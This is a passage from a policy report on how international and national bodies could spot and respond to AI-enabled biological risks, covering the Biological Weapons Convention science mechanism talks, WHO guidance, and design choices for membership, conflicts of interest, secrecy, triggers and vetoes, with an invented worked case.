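The experts would serve as individuals, and three new staff would support them. The mechanism could only advise.

The open group would have very little time. Meetings in Geneva usually run for six hours a day, so if every state sent an expert, each would have about seven and a half minutes to speak over four days. The committee and the temporary groups would therefore do most of the serious work.

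The draft also requires the Review Group to adopt its review by consensus, but the review must include minority views. This safeguard is essential because one government's expert could otherwise delete a warning that embarrassed that government. Speakers from existing advisory bodies told UNIDIR that openly recording disagreement is legitimate and often more useful than a single agreed view.

A more serious weakness for AI is that the experts might have to wait years for permission to study a new danger if it fell outside the themes a review conference had chosen. NTI, by comparison, scans AI and biology every six months. The draft also reserves no places for companies, so someone from industry could join only if a government used its single nomination on them.

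A trial suggests that the scientific part of the work is feasible. In February 2024, IAP, a global network of science academies, brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste for two days to act as an advisory body. They studied how AI might affect biological security and international cooperation, and stressed the need for continuous review. The trial could not show whether governments would let such a group work freely.

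### Why consensus has blocked it

One of the countries now raising objections once supported a version of this idea. In 2016, Russia formally proposed a scientific advisory committee, and the United States submitted a paper on how to review science effectively, according to IAP.

The current talks began after the 2022 review conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group decides by consensus, and one state undid its progress on the final evening of the December 2024 meeting, according to the Council on Strategic Risks' *Derailment of the Fifth Working Group* (2025). A year later, the group had agreed on only about half of its draft report (CBW Events, 2025).

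The draft was much closer to completion by the end of August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, says that negotiators had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally. They had decided that the Review Group would report to member states every year and that each review conference would receive a five-year compilation. They had also agreed how to fill vacancies on the committee.

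That percentage makes the talks look safer than they are. Each agreement is provisional, so if the whole report fails, no state has to honour the parts it accepted. Some of the hardest questions are also unresolved, such as which decisions the new bodies must make by consensus and what role the annual meetings should have. Delegates had not decided what to do about an expert who conceals a conflict of interest, which matters if companies are to take part.

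Agreement on the science mechanism also depends on a long-running trade dispute. Negotiators have paired the mechanism with a second one, to help countries use biology for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries want to keep control over sales of sensitive technology, while importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals. A government may therefore delay the science mechanism, even if it has no objection to it, in the hope of a concession on trade.

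Guthrie identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. A week before the August meeting, their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including this one. The United States also caused difficulties. It alone declined to join a consensus on wording about the regional and gender balance of the experts, and it opposed letting donors other than member states pay into the fund for the second mechanism.

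The working group's last session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the treaty still lacked a permanent body to assess science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* explains that delegates have until 11 December to finish, member states meet from 14 to 16 December, and the review conference follows in 2027.

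If the group succeeds, the 2027 conference could create the mechanism at once, 11 years after the Russian proposal. The chair wants to avoid a report that only starts another process, because governments might then have to wait until the next review conference in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, fears that "the whole process risks imploding" if the talks fail. Some delegates have privately discussed moving the work to another forum. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and avoids the dispute over peaceful cooperation.

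Delegates can still learn about new technology without a formal mechanism. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a briefing during the August session at which speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory would tell member states what current AI systems can do in biology. Few national bodies could bring American and Chinese developers together in front of so many governments. But the briefing was scheduled for only 45 minutes, and the companies could choose what to reveal. A standing committee could ask for more detail, compare the answers with other evidence and return to the subject the following year.

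Research presented at another August event could also help such a committee decide which information to ask for. Using hypothetical cases, researchers from King's College London and VERTIC, an organisation that specialises in checking compliance with treaties, mapped possible routes from obtaining a biological agent to making a weapon. They identified the visible signs each step might leave, then tested whether the voluntary reports that states already file under the treaty would reveal them, and found important gaps.

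### WHO's scan and guidance

WHO can raise the subject as a health issue, which is less likely to sound like an accusation than asking about weapons. Its work programme for 2019 to 2023 included monitoring developments in new scientific fields and giving guidance on them. In 2020, it consulted research funders, journals and scientific academies, which directly influence what scientists study and publish.

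WHO then organised an international horizon scan, published in 2021. In *Emerging technologies and dual-use concerns*, Kemp describes how experts from a range of disciplines examined developments that might cause concern over the following two decades and chose 15 priorities. The scan looked well beyond gain-of-function research because people could also misuse results from many other fields. Kemp was also the lead author of the British bioengineering scan and the 80 questions exercise, so overlap between their lists and WHO's is weaker confirmation than it may seem.

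A 20-year period suits an organisation that writes long-lasting guidance, but nobody can say before 2041 that a priority was a false alarm.

In 2022, WHO published a global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences. It covers accidents, laboratory security and the oversight of dual-use research, and encourages governments to use foresight methods such as horizon scanning. The scan was one of several contributions to the framework. WHO was already drafting the framework when the scan came out, so it is difficult to tell what the scan changed.

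WHO has since turned the framework into the Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool, which officials can use directly. The tool takes a government or institution through a series of questions, calculates a risk score and suggests which gaps to close first, according to UNIDIR. This could be especially useful to a country with no biosecurity agency. But governments assess themselves, and a ministry that wants a good score can give overly favourable answers.

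WHO also set up a technical advisory group on the responsible use of the life sciences, which gives it regular outside advice on dual-use research. WHO can respond to a new concern without waiting for a treaty conference, as it did with its February 2026 warning about mirror life. It can't inspect a laboratory or make a government follow its advice, and it has no routine access to intelligence about weapons programmes.

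### UN, Geneva and G7 bodies

The UN created a scientific panel on AI much faster than members of the Biological Weapons Convention have managed to create one on biology. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The United States objected but could not block the decision alone, because the Assembly can decide by majority vote.

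The panel's members serve as individuals. They must write an annual summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, which governments discuss at a UN dialogue. The summary gives countries without AI companies or testing institutes a shared account that no single developer or government controls. The panel must not address military questions or prescribe policies. It could report, for instance, that AI models are getting better at advising on laboratory work, but it is poorly placed to find out whether a hostile state is using that advice.

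The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation, publishes a survey of what researchers expect over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Its *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights* (2026) presents the fifth edition, which covers AI, pathogens and the effect of international rivalry on science. The survey introduces diplomats to subjects before their governments have taken fixed positions, which a national defence panel is less able to do.

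The 25-year outlook is of limited use as a warning system. Its section on pathogens concentrates on natural outbreaks and treatments, and the AI section says it is "extraordinarily difficult to know what's coming next". Long-range technology forecasts have a poor record, so the outlook is more useful for starting a discussion than for planning a defence.

The G7 countries work on biological weapons risks partly through the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction. The G8, which included Russia, founded the partnership in 2002, and it now has about 30 members and a working group on biological security. Members can pay for a safer laboratory or better disease detection in another country, and can coordinate to avoid funding the same project. They are mostly allies, so they can share sensitive information more easily than a UN body can, and Russia can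 no longer veto what they do. But neither Russia nor China belongs to the partnership, so governments outside it will give less weight to its warnings about either country.

### American and Chinese experts

Private dialogue can continue when official relations are poor. In the first half of 2026, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which has close links to China's foreign ministry, issued a joint statement of priorities for biosecurity and responsible innovation in AI and biotechnology. NTI publishes it alongside its horizon scans. In the statement, the two organisations oppose the creation of mirror organisms. Each government can also use it to see which safeguards experts on the other side might support.

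Private experts, unlike an official commission, can test an idea without committing their governments, and officials can ignore the idea without political damage if it fails. For the same reason, the statement does not oblige any laboratory or company to change what it does. The participants also cannot promise to share intelligence or report an accident.

Earlier cooperation shows how hard it is to turn such agreement into policy. In 2021, Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and IAP produced the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of voluntary principles for scientists' codes of conduct. The chair's October 2025 draft for the Biological Weapons Convention welcomed them as one useful model. But CBW Events reports that in August 2026 the American delegation proposed deleting the sentence mentioning them. Iran wanted member states only to "take note" of the guidelines.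 Earlier drafts had used the word "endorse", and China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

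## What membership, powers and secrecy rules would such a body need?

A cross-sector body needs members who hear about new technology early, a deadline by which someone must answer its warnings, and a way for trusted outsiders to check its secret work. It is harder to say whether it should also have the power to stop an experiment or the release of an AI model. Several groups have proposed designs since 2020, mostly for the United States.

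### Representatives or individuals?

Members can represent their sector or serve as individuals. Representatives can make commitments. A delegate from an association of DNA makers, for example, could promise that its companies will install a software update. But the delegate may also have to defend the association's position. Individual members are freer to contradict their employers, which is why members of the chemical weapons board serve as individuals.

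The European Union uses both approaches for its AI Act. The European Commission (2025) recruited 60 experts for a Scientific Panel "in a personal capacity", and they must be independent of any company that provides AI (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). The Commission also appointed a separate Advisory Forum through which companies and civil society can give their views (Digital Watch's *EU strengthens AI Act enforcement with new expert bodies*). Keeping companies off the panel protects it from commercial pressure, but it also means that no panel member works with an AI company's unreleased models.

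The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Rand Paul and Gary Peters, reserves places by expertise instead. Its nine-member board would have a director, five scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. At most four members, a minority, could be past or present staff or subcontractors of the Defense, Homeland Security or Energy departments, the intelligence director's office, or the main federal funder of infectious-disease research. The bill reserves no place for industry or AI, but that matters less for the board's main job of reviewing grant proposals than it would for spotting new risks.

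Individual membership, with a minimum number of people from each sector, would probably work best for spotting risks. The organisers would also need to look for the kinds of people earlier bodies left out. The UK's biosecurity council had no major DNA supplier and nobody from defence, and the 80 questions exercise had no specialist in laboratory safety.

Academics who build biological AI tools are another gap in membership. Steph Guerra, lead author on a new RAND biosecurity strategy, is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities, than about drug companies' data, which is mostly private already (Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026)). A body that already has two drug companies would therefore learn more by adding a university toolmaker than by adding a third drug company.

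Laboratory safety staff would need help from the security members. *Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance* (Evans, Beal and colleagues, 2020) reports that institutions increasingly ask these staff to assess security as well as safety, although many of the staff don't know how to think about malicious intent.

### Financial interests and research careers

People with inside knowledge often have something to gain from the body's decisions. The body can exclude them, make them disclose their interests, or let them give evidence without voting.

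Research on drug regulation gives a reason to avoid having only one company on a panel. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined 15 years of votes by almost 1,400 advisers to the US drug regulator. Advisers with financial ties only to the company whose product was under review were more likely to vote for it than advisers with no ties. Advisers who also had ties to its competitors were not. The ties did not necessarily cause the votes, because companies may choose advisers who already like their products.

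Disclosure alone is a weak remedy for conflicts of interest. In an experiment described in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. When these advisers had to disclose that incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not correct for it enough.

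Companies can also influence a body before anyone votes, by shaping its agenda. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, and 15 of them named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence. Although these are only expert opinions, they suggest a simple precaution. Any member should be able to add an item to the agenda, and no company employee should control the agenda.

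Research careers cause a similar problem, because a virologist whose next grant depends on a ruling can hardly be neutral about it. Under the Senate bill, members would have to disclose any part they had played in high-risk research, and the government's ethics director would review it as a potential conflict of interest. The board could then exclude the member from a decision or from the board itself. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* supports the bill and calls for advisers who are free of both agency bias and private financial interests.

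The case against excluding such people is that those who have done the experiments know best how they go wrong. It would usually be better to let them present evidence and answer questions, then leave before the vote. The same rule should apply to company employees when the body discusses their employer's product or a rival's. Someone paid by a biosecurity charity can be biased the other way, because they have a professional interest in alarming findings, but the bill singles out only participation in research.

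### How much should the body publish?

A more specific warning is more useful to the people who can fix the problem, but it may also be more useful to an attacker. A warning that "DNA screening has weaknesses" is of little use to anyone. From a warning that "this supplier's software misses toxins redesigned with this tool", the supplier learns what to repair, but an attacker also learns where to place an order. A published list of the ten worst gaps could therefore be an information hazard even if each gap was already known to somebody.

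Anyone can find mistakes in an open report, and well-meaning researchers can learn from it what to avoid. Openness worked well for mirror life, but it would be riskier for a cheap method that already works.

The opposite approach is to give every member a security clearance. The Senate bill would require members to have one before confirmation, including access to the most restricted programmes. A cleared board could compare a company's test results with intelligence about people seeking weapons. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say that without such a link, health agencies treat a strange biological signal only as a disease problem, while intelligence assessments rarely include live health data. They propose a cleared team in the US health department to pass information both ways.

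But clearances take time and usually rule out foreign experts. A cleared member from industry may also be unable to tell colleagues why they should change a product. The Federation of American Scientists argues that closed expert groups often produce threat assessments that reflect their own institutions' incentives. Secrecy makes this bias hard to correct, since outsiders can't count false alarms or find out whether officials ignored a warning.

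Two-tier publication is a compromise between secrecy and openness. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, for example, want a federal regulator to keep a secure database of AI incidents involving biology and send Congress anonymised lessons from it. Anonymity offers limited protection, because if only three companies could have built the model, readers will guess which one did.

RAND proposes a similar arrangement for data in *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, an August 2026 report that sets out nine measures to reduce the risk of an AI-enabled attack. Guerra told Axios that tiered access would let legitimate scientists use the datasets most open to misuse. The objection is that restrictions slow research and require someone to decide who counts as legitimate. An unknown researcher at a small university could have more trouble getting approval than an equally trustworthy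 famous one.

Evans and colleagues suggest dividing the tiers between descriptions of a particular gap in protection, which can be hazardous, and descriptions of how the system works, which are usually less so. A body could therefore keep a public register listing the date and general subject of every warning, who received it, when a reply was due and whether one came. The full text would go to an outside auditor with security clearance, who could later score it against what happened. The body would also have to review each secret warning every year, because there may be little reason to keep a flaw secret once suppliers have fixed it.

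### Advice, replies, triggers and vetoes

| Power | Best argument for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Quick to set up, and members can speak freely | Officials can ignore it |
| Duty to reply | Officials have to consider the warning and explain a refusal | A vague reply may satisfy the rule |
| Agreed triggers | People decide what to do before they are under pressure | They cover only dangers that somebody anticipated |
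| Authority to stop work | It works even on people who refuse to cooperate | Mistakes are costly, and the body becomes a target for lobbying |

Advisory bodies have often waited years for action, as the American biosecurity board did over DNA screening. The EU's Scientific Panel can demand attention much sooner by sending a "qualified alert" about a risk to the AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, as Stieffatre explains in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. But the European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of members to support an alert, which is 31 if all 60 places are filled. That much support is hard to get for a weak signal that only one or two members have seen. A threshold of ten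 members would produce more false alarms, but each would require only a short investigation by the office. The Commission appointed the panel in June 2026, so it has little record to judge yet.

Triggers fix the response in advance. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes a case from 2023, when H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people. Health officials compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years and found nothing unusual, so Panjabi advised waiting.

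Panjabi thinks AI and biology lack this discipline. On 6 October 2026, President Trump and the leaders of large AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. It leaves the companies largely free to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. Panjabi proposes three triggers:

| Trigger | Paired action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgement | Independent red-teaming of models before release |
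| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing tools for biological design systems |
| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesizers |

These triggers are sensible, but the pairs of triggers and actions are less precise than the one for bird flu. Some of the actions have to come before their triggers. Without tracing tools, for example, a supplier might never learn that a sequence came from AI. The word "substantially" also leaves room for argument when a decision is urgent. A more exact version could use METR's example of an important result, a rise of 15 percentage points in beginners' success rate, and name the official who must act within a set number of days.

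The right threshold depends on what the action costs. In principle, a government should act when

probability that the danger is real > cost of acting ÷ harm that acting would prevent if it is real.

Suppose that limiting access to a tool for two months costs $2 million and would prevent $200 million of harm if the danger is real. The limit is worthwhile if the probability that the danger is real is above 1 per cent. A permanent ban that costs $100 million and prevents the same harm is worthwhile only if that probability is above 50 per cent. Nobody can estimate the harm from an engineered pathogen this precisely, but the comparison shows why a brief, reversible measure should need much less evidence than a ban.

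A trigger can also release funding. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a trust fund for disease monitoring that would release emergency money automatically when an outbreak passed a set threshold, so officials would not have to wait for Congress. A smaller fund could work the same way to pay for urgent tests of a new AI tool.

The strongest option is a veto. The Senate bill's board would make binding decisions on whether agencies could fund high-risk research, according to *Senate Report 118-264* on an earlier version. The bill left committee in September 2025, and PolicySoup lists it on the Senate calendar. The veto would not cover privately funded work.

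Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would give a federal AI regulator power to set risk thresholds, test models and fine companies that break the rules. Developers, cloud providers and research institutions would have to report dangerous capabilities, misuse and failed safeguards. If Congress did not create a new regulator, CAISI would get these powers.

Fines could discourage the candour that a spotting body depends on. A company employee is unlikely to mention a worrying test result at a meeting if others there can punish the company for it. The Federation of American Scientists imagines a no-fault system for reporting suspicious DNA orders. Fines are compatible with such a system if companies face them for hiding an incident but not for reporting one. Separating risk-spotting from enforcement would be safer still, as in American aviation, where one agency investigates crashes and another regulates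 airlines. The spotting body would then decide whether the evidence met a trigger, and the regulator would have to act if it did.

### An invented case

Suppose a start-up plans to release an AI protein-design tool on 1 May. A DNA supplier tries an early version on harmless stand-ins for toxins and finds that its screening software misses 22 of 100 redesigned sequences. One of the supplier's employees sits on a cross-sector body and reports this on 1 March. The supplier also sells a competing design service, so the employee has a conflict of interest.

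The body could be an advisory panel that meets every three months, or it could agree with the government on a test result that triggers mandatory action. For example, if certified screening software misses more than 10 of 100 test sequences, a public institute would have to repeat the test within 14 days. If the institute confirms the result, the regulator would have to warn suppliers in confidence and limit the tool to verified users for up to 60 days while the suppliers repair their software.

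| Date | Advisory panel | Body with triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The member emails the secretary, who adds the subject to April's agenda | The member reports the result and declares the competing service |
| 3 March | No action | Staff see that the result meets the trigger and send the tool to the institute |
| 17 March | No action | The institute finds 19 misses, and the regulator warns suppliers and limits access |
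| 14 April | Members suspect a commercial motive and ask officials to look into it | Suppliers finish their repair, and a new test finds 3 misses |
| 1 May | The start-up releases the tool to everyone | The start-up releases the tool to everyone, on schedule |
| 1 June | Officials are still deciding who should run a test | The public register shows a warning about screening and the dates of the response |

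The repeat test is the most important difference because it lets the body use information from someone with a commercial motive without having to trust that person. If the supplier had used outdated software, the institute would have found few misses and closed the case after one test. Chance would rarely cause a false alarm either. If the software really missed 5 per cent of such sequences, a test of 100 would show more than 10 misses only about 1 per cent of the time. But if it missed 15 per cent, the test would fail to meet the trigger about one time in ten.

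An energetic chair of the advisory panel could have got the same result by telephoning the minister on 1 March, but that would depend on who held the post. The triggers also have limits. If the start-up had already posted the tool for anyone to download, limiting access would do little, and only the suppliers' repair would help. No trigger would have applied to a danger nobody anticipated, so the body would also need a general rule, for example that any third of its members can demand a public reply within 14 days.

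### Temporary, permanent or private

A temporary commission can attract senior people who would not take a permanent post, and it has to finish its work. But it may disband before the government acts. For example, the biotechnology commission is about to disband, and mandatory DNA screening is still not law.

A board created by law lasts longer in theory, although a president has dismissed all the members of one and Congress has stopped funding another. The Senate's research bill would let the president remove members only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The president would have to report the grounds to Congress within ten days and normally publish them. This would make a mass dismissal without explanation harder, but Congress could still cut the board's budget.

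An independent agency would have its own staff and could act between meetings. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025), from Texas A&M's Bush School, argues that the agency must be separate from any department that funds, conducts or promotes biological research, and compares it with regulators of air travel and nuclear power. NTI (2025) also wants an independent agency, but as an innovation hub with partnerships between government and companies. These partnerships could bring the agency information early, but relying on them may make it reluctant to criticise its partners.

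The Federation of American Scientists claims that an agency built to its specification would have introduced DNA screening in 18 months instead of two decades. That is plausible for the technical work, but part of the delay came from the White House and Congress, which a new agency could not have overruled. The federation sets seven requirements for the agency, including oversight of private research and a duty to see each solution through to use. These would remedy faults in the present system, but they would concentrate responsibility in one agency, so a weak director or a hostile administration could do more damage.

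Another objection is that central control may be too rigid. In *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the biosafety specialist David Gillum criticises recent proposals as "top-down, rigid, and reactive" because they concentrate on federally funded research at the proposal stage. He still wants national leadership, but with oversight throughout a project. A reply in *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety* agrees that a national agency would fit the biotechnology commission's recommendations, and objects that some research now gets heavy oversight while much of the rest gets very little.

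Congress could settle part of this argument by passing S.3741, the DNA screening bill titled the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Section 6 would give the White House science office 90 days to review federal biosecurity powers and write a plan. A report to Congress on whether the government needs a new body would be due within another 90 days.

A non-profit organisation is the easiest kind of body to start and the hardest for a government to abolish. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, for example, has operated since 2014 under presidents of both parties. But a non-profit depends on its funders and cannot make anyone reply. It can do useful work while a government decides whether to create a stronger body.

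In *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry*, Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues (2022) proposed a national coordinating body for the UK with five parts: a steering committee, an administrative office, a strategy group, working groups on new technologies, and an office for contact with industry and researchers. They wanted participants from government, political parties and civil society. The working groups could bring in specialists as subjects changed, but the steering committee would choose those specialists and might keep inviting people it already knew. The proposal also gave the body no power to demand a reply. The government had already rejected a parliamentary committee's call for a national biosecurity centre, and in 2023 it created an advisory council instead.

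These proposals are less independent of each other than they look. Sam Weiss Evans led the 2020 paper on experiments in governance, which Gillum co-authored, and is the contact for the federation's paper. Beth Cameron contributed to the Belfer Center report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues and commented on the federation's paper. The proposals may well be right that the American system is fragmented, but their agreement partly reflects the views of one circle of specialists.

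### One body or two?

A single body for biology and AI would suit cases like the invented one, where the danger comes from an AI tool and the fix comes from DNA suppliers. It would also reduce the number of connections officials have to maintain. According to an account in CSPO's *Advisor* of a 2026 talk at Arizona State University, Evans counts more than nine federal agencies involved in gene synthesis alone. Nine agencies would need 36 links (9 × 8 ÷ 2) to all keep in touch with each other directly, but only nine if they went through a central body.

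Many biological risks, such as mirror life, do not depend on AI, and AI testers also deal with hacking and other dangers. A body covering both fields might neglect whichever was less prominent that year. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues prefer linked organisations. The AI regulator they propose would consult biologists in other departments and could also cover small models trained on biological data, which a rule based only on computing power would miss. An "AI Safety Fusion Cell" within CAISI would put AI specialists in the same office as experts from the health, defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies.

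Linked bodies seem the better choice, provided they share one address for warnings. Each might still assume the other is dealing with a problem. That risk would be smaller if the joint office had to name, within three days, one official responsible for each warning.

### Trying out a design first

Evans and colleagues argue that governments should treat biosecurity rules as experiments. Designers would write down what they expect a rule to achieve, choose measurements in advance, and change the rule if the results are poor. The FBI, for example, began working closely with university and amateur biologists because it believed cooperation would improve security. It surveyed scientists' views of law enforcement, but could have learned more by also deciding at the start how to tell whether the cooperation was working.

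The iGEM competition, in which about 6,000 students and amateurs from more than 40 countries design biological systems, shows how this can work. Every year its organisers predict how changes to their safety rules will affect the teams, then review cases that tested the system or that it failed to catch. They found that comparing sequences with known pathogens produced false alarms and missed other security concerns, so they began to screen for what a sequence does. After a student team claimed in 2016 to be building a gene drive, which spreads a gene quickly through a wild population, iGEM was among the first organisations to write a policy on gene drives.

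Evans and colleagues accept that such experiments are limited, because security rules must not fail catastrophically and nobody fully controls the conditions. Participants in a student competition are also more cooperative than people in the wider world. The approach suits tasks that can fail safely, such as getting information to the right person quickly.

S.3741 would create a place for such trials. Section 5 would give NIST's head a year to set up a "governance sandbox" where companies, academics and officials could test biosecurity tools and different levels of regulation. NIST could use it to compare designs for a cross-sectoral body before Congress chose one. It could set up two small panels with similar members, one purely advisory and the other with triggers, and give both the same 20 invented warnings over a year, a mix of serious dangers and false alarms. NIST would then measure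 how many of each reached an official who could act, and how long the serious warnings took.
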